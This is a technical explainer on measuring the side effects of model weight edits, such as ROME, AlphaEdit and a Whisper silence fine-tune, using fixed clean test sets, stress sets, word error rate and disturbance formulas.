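# Finding the side effects of weight edits: fixed clean test sets and stress sets

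## Weight edits, test sets and error rates

A weight edit is a deliberate, limited change to the parameters of a trained model. Engineers use weight edits to correct a single fault without retraining the model, such as a language model giving the wrong location for a building or a speech recogniser outputting sentences when nobody is speaking. The parameters that produce the fault also help process the model's other inputs, so an edit can fix the fault but make the model worse on inputs that nobody tested.

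*Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) is a typical case. It tested the large-v3 version of Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 short recordings of city sounds such as air conditioners and street music. Whisper produced text for 99.97% of them. The researchers then retrained a small part of the model on 105 hours of audio without speech, with an empty transcript as the right answer for all of it, and the share fell to 15.51%. The error rate rose from 2.12% to 2.19% on LibriSpeech test-clean, a standard set of recordings of people reading English aloud, and from 4.07% to 4.13% on test-other, its harder companion.

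The edit removed most of the fault and the clean score held steady, but those figures don't measure how the edited model handles a telephone call, a sentence in Malay, or a quiet speaker next to a fan. A side effect is any change that the edit was not meant to cause, and a regression is a side effect that makes the model worse. To find either, an evaluator compares the edited model with the base model, which is the model before the edit.

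### What an edit changes

Whisper and most current language models are transformers, which process a sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by numbers called weights. The large Whisper model has about 1.55 billion weights, spread over 32 encoder layers and 32 decoder layers. Within a layer, the attention part brings in information from other positions in the sequence, and the feed-forward part transforms each position on its own. The attention part is divided into heads (20 in the large model), each of which has its own subset of the weights and combines information from other positions in its own way. An engineer can therefore switch off or retrain one head without changing the weights of the others. Wang and colleagues retrained heads 1, 6 and 11 in every decoder layer, for a total of 96 heads.

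One way to edit weights is to retrain a few parts of a model while the rest stay frozen. Another is to calculate the change. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed a language model's completion of "The Space Needle is located in the city of" from "Seattle" to "Paris". Their method, ROME, first searches for an output of one feed-forward layer that leads to the new answer. It then solves for a change to one weight matrix that produces this output and disturbs other associations as little as possible. It estimates those associations from a sample of Wikipedia text. The change has rank one, meaning that it is the product of one column of numbers and one row. A low-rank change is a sum of a few such products.

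Masking is a cruder edit that sets the output of a component, such as a head, to zero, while pruning removes the component permanently. Both remove any useful work the head did along with the fault. Wang and colleagues masked heads to find which ones contributed to the unwanted text, then trained the three that contributed most, hoping to keep more of the original accuracy.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a widely used way of training a small change to a weight matrix. The method freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA has the same shape as W₀. The model then computes with W₀ + BA. For one of Whisper's 1,280-by-1,280 attention matrices and a rank of 8, the two thin matrices hold 20,480 numbers, compared with 1,638,400 in the original. While BA is stored separately, it is an adapter that an engineer can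 remove. Merging means adding BA to W₀ and storing the sum. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original model but different weights.

An edit with few free parameters can still change many weights, and many inputs pass through those weights. BA is the same size as W₀, so merging it may change nearly every entry of W₀. The same is true of ROME's rank-one update.

Activation steering, by contrast, leaves the weights alone and changes the model's intermediate results while it runs. In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write it as h′ = h + Δh, where software adds a vector Δh to the hidden state h when a trigger fires and adds nothing otherwise. They also point out that a weight update ΔW has a similar effect, since it adds ΔW·a to the hidden state, where a is the activation that reaches the edited matrix. When the trigger is off, the steered model returns exactly what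 the base model would have returned. A merged weight edit is always active, though what it adds may be large or negligible, depending on a.

### Three criteria for an edit

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, set out the criteria that papers on editing still use. Reliability means that the edited model gives the new answer to the very input the edit was for. Generalisation means that it also gives the new answer to rewordings of that input. Locality, which some papers call specificity, means that its behaviour outside the edit's scope stays as it was. In symbols, with f for the base model, f′ for the edited model and y′ for the new answer:

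f′(x) = y′ if x lies within the scope of the edit, and f′(x) = f(x) if it does not.

After the Space Needle edit, the model should complete the original sentence with "Paris", name Paris when a user asks where to find the Space Needle, and still place Seattle's other landmarks in Seattle. The criteria also apply fairly easily to speech. An edit like the Whisper one should produce empty transcripts for the noises in its training data (reliability) and for other kinds of noise (generalisation), and leave transcripts of actual speech unchanged (locality).

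Researchers score locality in two ways, and the results can disagree. *HoReN* (2026), a paper on making many edits in sequence, compares the edited model's output with the original model's, token by token. Meng and colleagues, in one of their tests, counted how often the edited model answered unrelated questions correctly. If the original model already answered such a question incorrectly and the edited model repeats the mistake, the first method scores perfect locality, while the second counts a failure that the edit did not cause.

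Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* for measuring against the base model. Their argument is sound for detecting side effects, but an evaluator still needs correct answers to tell which of two different outputs is better. Some papers add broader tasks for this purpose. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) compares scores before and after editing on four such tasks, including open-domain question answering.

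### The test sets

An edit is local if it leaves the model's behavior unchanged on every input outside the edit's scope. No test can cover all of those inputs, so evaluators have to sample them, and the side effects they find depend on where the samples come from.

The probe set contains the inputs used to find, fit and tune the edit, and the probe distribution is the population those inputs came from. A fixed clean set is a curated set of easy inputs that doesn't change. Evaluators run it before and after every edit so that they can compare scores across edits. A stress set differs from both the probe set and the clean set in some way that may expose damage. It can be noisy, spontaneous or targeted. A noisy set consists of known inputs with measured interference added. A spontaneous set consists of inputs that people produced for their own purposes, not from a test script. A targeted set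 consists of inputs the evaluator chose to check for damage this particular edit could have caused.

| Set | Speech example | Text example |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | City noises and other non-speech audio that served to choose and train the heads | Prompts about the Space Needle that served to compute the update |
| Fixed clean | LibriSpeech test-clean | MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions |
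| Noisy | Read speech mixed with pub noise at a set level | Questions in which a program has misspelled a set share of the words |
| Spontaneous | Companies' earnings calls | Prompts that real users typed into a chatbot |
| Targeted | Recordings in which somebody really does say "thank you for watching" | Questions about other landmarks in Seattle |

The noise level in the third row is usually a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 10 decibels the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at 0 decibels the two are equal. Real recordings often belong in several rows, since a meeting can be both spontaneous and noisy. Making a noisy set from clean recordings helps because the words stay the same and only the interference changes.

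A set's row depends on how people have used it. Wang and colleagues chose their heads by the effect on UrbanSound8K and later reported their main result on the same clips. They also tracked the test-clean error rate when deciding how long to train. They therefore used both sets to tune the edit, so by the definitions above both belong partly to its probe set. The figures may well be accurate for those recordings but are probably somewhat optimistic as estimates for new ones.

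### From audio to text

The "thank you for watching" in the table refers to a peculiarity in how Whisper works. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows and pads shorter recordings to that length. It first computes a spectrogram, a grid of numbers showing the energy in each frequency band at each moment. The grid has 3,000 columns, one for every 10 milliseconds. It has 80 frequency bands in earlier versions of Whisper and 128 in later ones, according to *DiCoW* (2025), which adapts Whisper to follow one speaker among several. The encoder turns this grid into 1,500 vectors. The decoder then produces the transcript one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it uses the encoder's vectors and the tokens it has already produced to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It stops when it produces a special end token.

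*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the paper by Whisper's developers, describes the decoder as an "audio-conditional language model". Clear speech determines most of the decoder's word choices, but silence or a humming fan determines very few, and the probabilities then depend mainly on which words tend to follow which in the internet transcripts it was trained on. The decoder can then produce fluent text that corresponds to nothing in the audio, which in speech recognition is called a hallucination. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) gives this explanation and lists "thank you for watching" among the phrases that recur over audio that doesn't contain them. To return an empty transcript, the decoder would have to give the end token the highest probability before any word.

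Radford and colleagues trained Whisper to predict a no-speech token for segments without speech. They found that the token's probability alone did not identify these segments reliably, so they combined it with a second threshold on the probability of the output text. These checks are part of the decoding software, not the weights. According to Zolkepli, vLLM, a program that companies use to run models in production, has neither check. Engineers who use vLLM therefore have a reason to edit the weights.

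### Counting errors

The usual measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate (WER). A program aligns the recogniser's output with a reference transcript so that as few corrections as possible turn one into the other, and counts the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I. With N words in the reference,

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

If the reference is "the committee will meet again on Tuesday to discuss costs" and the output is "the committee will meet on Thursday to discuss the costs", the WER is 30%. The output has three errors against a ten-word reference: it omits "again" (a deletion), replaces "Tuesday" with "Thursday" (a substitution) and adds "the" before "costs" (an insertion). WER counts the extra article as much as the wrong day, although only the wrong day would make someone miss the meeting.

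Insertions have no upper limit, so WER can exceed 100%. If a speaker says "thank you" and the recogniser returns "thank you for watching and see you next time", the seven extra words over a two-word reference give a WER of 350%. If nobody speaks, N is zero and WER is undefined. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the hallucination rate, the share of non-speech clips for which Whisper returned any text. This rate can depend on whether outputs without words count. On Zolkepli's 42 silent clips, the large-v3 model produced output for every clip, but only 61.9% of the outputs contained words. The rest contained only marks such as a full stop.

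Formatting also affects WER. Writing "you're" for "you are" counts as an error unless software first converts both transcripts to one style. Radford and colleagues saw WER drop by as much as half on some datasets after this normalisation, so transcripts from the base and edited models have to go through the same normaliser. For languages written without spaces between words, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai, researchers use the character error rate (CER), which applies the same formula to characters. They often write it as a decimal, so a CER of 1.05 means 105%.

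A rise in WER from 2.12% to 2.19% means seven more errors in every ten thousand words. This is a net figure, so the edited model may have made seven new errors and corrected none, or made 107 new errors and corrected 100. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by counting flips, the test items whose result changes in either direction between the base model and the edited model. Almost any change to the weights would cause some flips, so evaluators can use a matched random edit, a random change of the same size in the same place, as a control. The loss is acceptable if it is within the tolerance margin, the largest loss on a test set that the evaluator agreed to accept before seeing the scores.

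## Why an edit that is harmless on one set can do damage on another

ROME limits how much an edit disturbs other associations, but only on its sample of Wikipedia text. On inputs unlike that sample, the same edit can have a much larger effect. For a single layer, a short formula gives the size of this effect, whether the model processes text or speech.

### A computed edit and its disturbance

The matrix to be edited, W, takes a vector k and returns Wk. Meng and colleagues treat this as a lookup, in which k is a key that encodes, for example, the words "Space Needle", and Wk is the value stored under it. To find the key k∗ for a subject, they run the model on the subject's name with different short random prefixes and average the vectors that reach W at the last token of the name. The new value, v∗, is the output that leads the model to answer "Paris". The required change is r = v∗ − Wk∗,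 so the edit must add a matrix D to W for which Dk∗ = r.

Many matrices D meet this condition, but they differ in their effect on every other key k, because the edit adds Dk to the layer's output for that key as well. Nobody has the full set of keys that a model stored during training, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out, so editing methods rely on a sample. They summarise the sample by its second-moment matrix C, the average of kkᵀ. Each diagonal entry of C is the mean square of one coordinate of the keys, and the other entries show how the coordinates vary together.

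The best D for the sample is the one with the smallest average |Dk|². It can be worked out one row at a time. Row dᵢ must satisfy dᵢ·k∗ = rᵢ, and it contributes dᵢᵀCdᵢ to the average. At the minimum Cdᵢ is a multiple of k∗, so dᵢ is a multiple of C⁻¹k∗. Scaling each row to meet its condition gives

D = r (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗),

which is ROME's update. It is easier to read as D = r uᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k∗ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗). Then Dk = r (u·k). The edit therefore adds some multiple of the same vector r to the layer's output for every key. The multiple u·k is 1 for the target and, if the edit is local, close to 0 for everything else. At this layer, a side effect is a weaker or reversed version of the intended change, not random noise.

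For a population of inputs whose keys have second-moment matrix C′, the mean squared disturbance is

|r|² uᵀC′u = |r|² (k∗ᵀC⁻¹C′C⁻¹k∗) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)².

An example with two coordinates shows the problem. Let C = diag(1, 0.01), so the sampled keys have a mean square of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second. Let k∗ = (1, 1) and |r| = 1. Then C⁻¹k∗ = (1, 100), k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗ = 101 and u = (1/101, 100/101). The disturbance on the sampled distribution is 1/101, or about 0.0099. Now suppose we run the edited model on inputs whose keys have a mean square of 1 in both coordinates, so C′ = diag(1, 1). The disturbance is then 10001/10201, or about 0.98. This is roughly 99 times larger than before and almost as large as the change to the target.

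This happens because the minimisation put nearly all of the edit on the second coordinate, which is barely present in the sample. A given weight there adds only a hundredth as much to the quantity being minimised as the same weight on the first. In a speech recogniser, the first coordinate might respond to any clearly read English sentence and the second to Malay or a poor telephone line. Testing the edit on more read English would give the same 0.0099, only more precisely.

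An edit that ignored C would spread the change evenly, with u = (0.5, 0.5). It would disturb the sample about 25 times as much as ROME's edit does, but the new inputs only about half as much. So protecting the sample can make an edit more harmful on other inputs. The third row of the table below shows an edit that uses only the second coordinate.

| Edit | u | Disturbance on the sample | Disturbance when C′ = diag(1, 1) |
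|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores C | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.2525 | 0.50 |
| Minimises disturbance on the sample | (0.0099, 0.9901) | 0.0099 | 0.98 |
| Uses only the second coordinate | (0, 1) | 0.0100 | 1.00 |

Many methods relax the requirement that Dk∗ equal r exactly. In Liu and colleagues' general form, the edit minimises the error on the target plus λ times the disturbance on the sample. For a single target, raising λ only multiplies the D above by s/(s + λ), where s = k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗. In the example s is 101, so setting λ to 101 halves the change to the target and cuts both disturbances to a quarter, but the larger is still 99 times the smaller.

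### Null-space methods

A stricter approach is to allow no disturbance on the sample at all. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and look for its null space, the set of directions in which none of these keys has any component. They then multiply the update by P, a matrix that keeps only the part lying in those directions. Since PK₀ = 0,

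(W + DP)K₀ = WK₀.

The layer's output stays the same for the sampled keys and any combination of them, however large D is. The proof doesn't cover a key with a component outside their span, and the projected edit acts only on that component. A null-space method that counted the second coordinate of the example as empty would produce the third row of the table.

In practice, the second coordinate might well count as empty. The eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ measure how heavily the sample uses each direction, and they are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat every eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that a null space estimated from a finite sample of keys can only be approximate, so the guarantee is approximate too. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured the effect on Llama 3 and found that AlphaEdit did disturb the preserved keys, and did so more as edits accumulated. The disturbance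 was often larger than that of MEMIT, a successor to ROME that makes many edits at once and has no such guarantee.

The projection also weakens the edit if much of k∗ lies in the directions that existing keys use heavily, as *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out. The engineer can accept a weaker edit or scale up what is left. Suppose k∗ in the example were (1, 0.1). The projection would leave only the 0.1, so producing the full change r would take a weight of 10 on the second coordinate. On inputs with C′ = diag(1, 1), the mean squared disturbance would be 100.

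Results on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts that Meng and colleagues built for testing edits, are consistent with this. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 such edits to Llama 3 and then asked about neighbouring subjects, such as other people with the same employer. The model gave the true answer a higher probability than the inserted one for 89.48% of these questions before editing and 67.88% afterwards. This was still the best result among the methods they compared; MEMIT scored 51.56%. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiment and got 68.96%. They describe the guarantee as local to one fixed sample of preserved knowledge. Some of the loss may come from leaks on the sampled keys and some from neighbours outside the sample, but these scores can't separate the two.

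*FisherEdit* (2026) raises the question of whether the projection, the penalty on large updates or the eigenvalue threshold preserves the rest of the model's knowledge, and the answer isn't certain. The clearest evidence for the projection comes from speech synthesis. In *SonoEdit*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited Orpheus-TTS, a text-to-speech system that uses a language model, because it mispronounced many names. They tested it on 300 names from six languages, with each name in ten sentences. They took the protected keys from LibriTTS, a speech collection derived from LibriSpeech.

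| Version of the model | WER on the names | Overall WER |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.4% | 3.12% |
| Edited with the projection | 2.8% | 3.15% |
| Edited without the projection | 2.5% | 9.84% |

Overall WER here covers sentences that the edit was not meant to change. An evaluator who checked only the names would have chosen the edit without the projection, which more than tripled the errors elsewhere. The projection helped on the sentences that Singh and colleagues tested, but they acknowledge that a shift in the inputs after deployment could weaken the guarantee. Some of them work for Smallest AI, a speech technology company, so an independent replication would make the result more convincing.

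### Decision margins and suppressed speech

A disturbance inside a model affects users only if it changes the output. When a model outputs the token with the highest score, whether the output changes depends on the margin, the gap between that score and the next highest. A large disturbance may not change the output if the margin is wide, and a small one can change it if the margin is narrow.

A toy recogniser with a single score shows how this can lead to deleted speech. The score is the evidence that somebody is speaking plus a fixed bias, and the recogniser writes text if the score is positive. The base model's bias is 3, so it writes text even over room tone, the faint background sound of an empty room. The edit lowers the bias to 0.

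| Input | Evidence | Sum before the edit | Sum after the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room tone | −2 | 1 | −2 | Falls silent, as intended |
| Clear speech | 8 | 11 | 8 | Unaffected |
| A faint real phrase | −1 | 2 | −1 | Deleted |

The edit silences every input whose sum was between 0 and 3. The sums for clear speech were far outside that range, so a clean test set of such recordings would show no change. The damage depends on how much real speech falls within the range, which could be almost none in a set of audiobooks but much more in calls from a moving car.

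A smaller edit would work better in this case. With a bias of 1.5, room tone has a sum of −0.5 and produces no text, while the faint phrase has a sum of 0.5 and is still transcribed. But if a humming fridge had evidence of −0.5, no bias could stop the recogniser from writing text for the fridge and still let it transcribe the phrase. Changing the bias affects how readily the recogniser writes text, but only changing the evidence can make it better at telling speech from noise. Either kind of edit lowers the hallucination rate on non-speech clips, so an engineer can't tell from that rate which kind they have made.

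The training data in *Calm-Whisper* did little to prevent the model from learning to stay silent over faint speech. All 105 hours had an empty transcript as the right answer, so training never penalised silence. Wang and colleagues limited the risk by training only three heads per layer and by tracking the error rate on clean speech. In the extreme case, an edited recogniser also produces no transcript for ordinary speech, which has happened with some fine-tuned versions of Whisper.

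Real models choose among thousands of tokens, but a similar margin exists. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, write it as

log(p / (1 − p)) = z − log Σ exp(z′),

where p is the probability of the target token, z is its score and the sum runs over the scores z′ of all the other tokens. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective, rewards any increase in p. Training can achieve this by raising z or by pushing the other scores down. The two are equivalent for the target but not for other inputs, because pushing the other scores down can change how those tokens rank against one another. Cross-entropy also continues to reward a wider margin after the target has become the obvious choice.

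Jeong and colleagues' method, KLOD, stops rewarding the target token once its probability reaches 0.85, and it penalises changes in the relative probabilities of the other tokens. They compared it with LocFT-BF, a fine-tuning method that changes the same matrix without these limits. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, both methods scored above 99% on the edited prompts, so testing on those prompts alone would not have shown a difference between them. Locality, measured against the base model's predictions, was 44.75% for KLOD and 1.87% for LocFT-BF. KLOD generalised less well to reworded prompts, scoring 47.37% against 55.83%.

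The toy recogniser doesn't show how far the effects of a real weight edit can spread. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) explains that adding a bias to one token's score changes only that score, whereas changing a hidden state affects every token's score in ways that are hard to bound. An edit meant to make Whisper stop sooner can therefore also change which words it writes.

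### Edits made by training

Training an edit, as Wang and colleagues did, does not involve computing a matrix C, but the training inputs have a similar role. For a matrix that receives x, each step of plain gradient descent adds a multiple of g xᵀ, where g depends on the error. The step does not change the matrix's output for an input at right angles to every training input. If the model were a single matrix, the edit would therefore leave such inputs unaffected, but it can affect them when training changes two matrices in sequence.

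Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied this in a two-layer linear model, f(x) = vᵀFx, where F turns the input into features and v, called the head, turns the features into an output. Suppose F is already good from earlier training and v starts at random or at zero. Fine-tuning both then changes the features only in the directions that the training inputs span, but the same head has to work with both the changed and the unchanged features. Kumar and colleagues proved that, when the original features are good enough, some error remains on inputs outside the training span throughout training, so stopping early doesn't remove it.

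For example, suppose the right output is x₁ + x₂, the feature weights F start at the ideal (1, 1), the head v starts at 0, and x₂ is 0 in all the training data. Training only v gives v = 1, and the model is right on every input. Training both v and F gives v ≈ 0.79 and F ≈ (1.27, 1). The model is still right on the training data, because 0.79 × 1.27 is about 1, but for the input (0, 1) it now outputs 0.79 instead of 1.

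Weight edits usually start from a trained head, which can make the damage worse when the edit is meant to suppress something. Suppose the same model starts at v = 1 and F = (1, 1) and is trained to output 0 whenever x₂ = 0, much as an engineer might train a recogniser to output nothing on noise. The head and the first entry of F shrink together. When the output for (1, 0) has fallen from 1 to 0.01, both equal 0.1. The output for (0, 1), which never appeared in training, has also fallen from 1 to 0.1. It would have stayed at 1 if the head had been frozen. Freezing most of a model, as Wang and colleagues did, offers some of this protection, although an attention head itself contains matrices that multiply one another.

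LoRA also trains two matrices, A and B, which are applied to the input in that order. Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. For an input x at right angles to all the training inputs, plain gradient descent leaves Ax at its random starting value while B moves away from zero. The merged edit then adds BAx to the layer's output, which is an arbitrary mixture of the changes learned from the training inputs.

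Kumar and colleagues also tested image classifiers, comparing fine-tuning the whole model with training only a new head. Fine-tuning had higher average accuracy on test images like the training data (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower average accuracy on ten sets that differed from it (59.3% against 66.2%). It did better on only two of the ten, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which were designed to replicate the original test sets. An evaluator with only those two sets would have picked the method that did worse on the other eight. The experiment compares two ways of adapting a model to a new task, not a model before and after a small edit, so its figures don't show how much damage an edit does.

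The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the outcome. In the linear model, features outside the training span don't move at all. In a real network that classified animals, the features of unfamiliar images moved an average distance of 0.0167, almost as far as the 0.0188 for familiar images. The difference is in the predicted direction and exceeds the stated uncertainty of 0.0001, but deep networks evidently change a great deal outside their training data.

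Kumar and colleagues' remedy was to train the head first and then the whole model, which raised accuracy on the shifted sets to 68.9% in their tests. According to *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), the remedy only delays the distortion. In its experiments on small nonlinear networks, head-first training ended with about as much distortion as ordinary fine-tuning, but a penalty for moving away from the original weights kept distortion low. Yang (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, reports a related effect in image classifiers trained on a single domain. These classifiers lose feature directions that don't help separate the training classes, even when they start from a model trained on many domains. They also tend to get worse at recognising unfamiliar inputs.

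Measuring how far the features moved cannot replace checking the outputs. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) describes experiments that rotated a model's internal vectors without changing the distances between them. The effect on behaviour still varied with the state of the model. An evaluator could therefore find the features largely intact in a model whose answers have changed.

### Where the linear account stops

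The disturbance formula is exact for one matrix, given the keys that reach it, but the rest of a deep network can enlarge, absorb or transform the disturbance. A change in one layer alters the inputs to every later layer, so MEMIT, which edits several layers in turn, recomputes the target keys after each one, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* describes. A second-moment matrix from the base model also becomes less accurate as edits accumulate. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* shows that repeated additive edits increase the norm of the edited matrix and make it stretch some directions much more than others.

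The model's architecture matters too. Gemma-2, a language model from Google, rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the hidden state, so an edit's contribution doesn't grow in proportion to its size. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit made Gemma-2 prefer the new answer for only 45.25% of CounterFact edits, compared with over 99% for the three models in the original AlphaEdit paper. They suspect the rescaling is the cause, but they didn't remove it to check.

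In text generation, the model's output also becomes part of its input. If an edit changes one token near the start of a transcript, every later step is computed from a different history, and the keys no longer match those assumed in the formula. A tiny disturbance can therefore produce a completely different sentence. If the later layers are insensitive to the direction of r, or the margin is wide enough, even a large disturbance may change nothing.

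Even where the formula is accurate, it gives an average, which can hide rare failures. In the two-coordinate example, the second coordinate had a mean square of 0.01 on the sample. That could mean that every sampled key had a small value there, around 0.1, or that 99% of them had zero and 1% had a value of 1. In the second case, one sampled input in a hundred receives almost the full edit, although the mean squared disturbance is still 0.0099. An evaluator can check for this by computing u·k for each input separately. The calculation needs no reference transcripts or correct answers, so it can also help to pick out the inputs most worth testing from a large store of unlabelled calls or prompts.

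## The fixed clean set: what it catches and what it misses

The fixed clean set usually takes the least effort to run, so evaluators tend to start with it. If the edited model does much worse on it than the base model, the edit has failed and there is little point in testing further.

### Freezing the comparison

The difference between two scores measures the effect of an edit only if nothing else changed between the runs. The evaluator therefore keeps a copy of the base weights and runs both models with the same software, numerical precision, batch size and decoding settings. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. The temperature was zero, which prevents random sampling, and beam search, which keeps several partial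 transcripts and chooses among them later, was turned off. Other settings would also work if both models used the same ones. The evaluator can check the set-up by running the base model twice, because any difference between those two runs comes from the set-up. For a language model, the evaluator must also fix the wording of the prompt and the rule for extracting an answer from the output.

Text normalisation is easy to get wrong. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) shows that Whisper's English normaliser turns "It's twelve twenty-five" into "it is 1225" but "It's 12:25" into "it is 12 25". If the first is the reference and the second is the output, the output is scored as having two errors against three reference words, although the two transcripts mean the same thing.

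Using the same normaliser for both models doesn't always solve this. Kacprzak and Fraś ran Whisper large-v3 on English speeches from the European Parliament, with and without a prompt that encouraged it to spell out numbers, as the reference transcripts did. With only basic normalisation, WER was 8.46% without the prompt and 8.38% with it, so the prompt seemed to help slightly. After they converted the numbers in both references and outputs to digits, WER was 7.87% without the prompt and 8.36% with it. The prompt made recognition worse, but the matching number style hid the loss. A weight edit could shift a model's number style in the same way. The risk is greater in other languages, because Whisper's normaliser converts numbers only in English. On a set of Polish parliamentary speeches, two correct transcripts, one with digits and one with words, differed in WER by more than two percentage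 points.

The test items must also stay the same. OpenSLR's *LibriSpeech ASR corpus*, the download page for LibriSpeech, provides checksums, short codes that evaluators can use to confirm that their copies match the originals. If the software fails on a clip for one model, the evaluator should leave that clip out for both models or count it as a failure.

Taking the base model's score from another paper can distort the measured effect of an edit, even when published scores are close. For large-v3, Aparin and colleagues measured a WER of 2.11% on test-clean and 4.02% on test-other, while Wang and colleagues reported 2.12% and 4.07%. These scores agree closely for two separate teams, especially since *Calm-Whisper* gives neither its decoding settings nor its normaliser. But the 0.05-point gap on test-other is almost as large as the 0.06-point rise that Wang and colleagues measured after their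 edit. Comparing Wang and colleagues' edited model with Aparin and colleagues' base score would give a rise of 0.11 points, nearly twice the real figure.

Hallucination rates are harder to compare across papers. On the same UrbanSound8K clips, the base model's hallucination rate was 99.97% in one paper and 95.98% in the other. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Aparin and colleagues left out clips whose text Whisper's silence checks would have suppressed. Their table still lists Wang and colleagues' 15.51% next to their own results, so its ranking is uncertain.

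### LibriSpeech test-clean and test-other

Panayotov, Chen and colleagues (2015) built the *Librispeech* corpus from LibriVox, a collection of audiobooks read by volunteers, and took the reference transcripts from the texts of the books. They left out genres with several readers per chapter, discarded a few recordings with severe audio problems, and made sure no speaker appeared in both the training and the test data.

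To sort the speakers by difficulty, they trained a recogniser on a different corpus, of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*, and ran it on the audiobooks. They ranked the speakers by WER and split the list roughly in the middle, putting those with lower error rates in the "clean" pool and the rest in "other". For test-clean, they drew 20 men and 20 women at random from the clean pool and used about eight minutes of speech from each, about 5 hours and 20 minutes in total. They drew another 40 speakers in the same way for dev-clean, a development set for tuning. For test-other, they deliberately chose harder speakers, drawing at random from the third quartile of a list sorted by difficulty, so test-other leaves out the hardest quarter of that list.

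"Other" means that one recogniser made more errors on these speakers. The cause could be an accent, an unusual reading style, a poor microphone or noise in the room. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, a public comparison of speech recognisers, label test-other as "noisier" audiobooks. Some of the recordings may well be noisier, but Panayotov and colleagues added no noise and did not select speakers by noise level. Test-other also has different speakers and sentences from test-clean. If an edit does more damage on test-other than on test-clean, an evaluator can't tell whether noise, accent or something else caused the difference.

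### Reasons to use a clean set, and its limits

Clean sets tend to have more reliable references than recordings of live speech. In *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird found possible reference errors in 40% of the clips they analysed from VoxPopuli, the collection of European Parliament speeches. These errors affected about 3% of the reference words, more than Whisper's total WER on test-clean. When references contain this many errors, an edit that makes transcripts more faithful to the audio could raise the measured WER.

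Clean scores also vary less by chance, because errors are rare. Test-clean contains roughly 50,000 words, so if errors were independent, the standard error would be about 0.06 points for a WER near 2% and 0.16 points for a WER near 15%. Many papers report LibriSpeech scores, so an evaluator can also quickly spot a faulty set-up. If the base model scored 6% on test-clean, the likely cause would be a software mistake.

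The main objection is that recognisers now make few errors on this speech. Athena's *WER are we?*, a list of published scores, gives the original LibriSpeech system a WER of 5.51% on test-clean and 13.97% on test-other. Whisper large-v3 has WERs of about 2.1% and 4.0%. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes scripted speech in an American accent as "often saturated", meaning scores have little room left to improve.

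Saturation makes it hard to rank good models on test-clean, but the set can still reveal serious damage from an edit because the error rate has plenty of room to rise. Smaller disturbances may not show, since decision margins tend to be wide on clear speech. Whisper large-v3 has an average WER of 7.44% over the leaderboard's eight sets of short English recordings, which include meetings and earnings calls. The harder sets probably contain many more words that a small disturbance could turn into errors.

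Some of the remaining errors on LibriSpeech also aren't recognition mistakes. Lebryk and colleagues point out that some references have "any one" and others "anyone". An edit that changed which spelling the model usually outputs could shift the score slightly without affecting recognition.

A model may also have seen the test material during training. Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* that the Pile, a large text collection used to train language models, contained the books behind 6,873 of the 11,126 transcripts in LibriSpeech's development and test sets. To measure the effect, they trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether the training text included books from the test sets, then built speech recognisers around them.

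The larger contaminated models gave the leaked sentences a higher probability, but their word error rates (WER) were not consistently lower. In recognisers that output plain text without punctuation, WER on leaked sentences fell from 3.94% to 3.50% in test-clean but rose from 6.85% to 6.97% in test-other. It also fell on test-clean sentences that had not leaked, from 3.96% to 3.61%. Contamination is therefore a real concern, but these results don't provide a reliable estimate of how much it improves WER.

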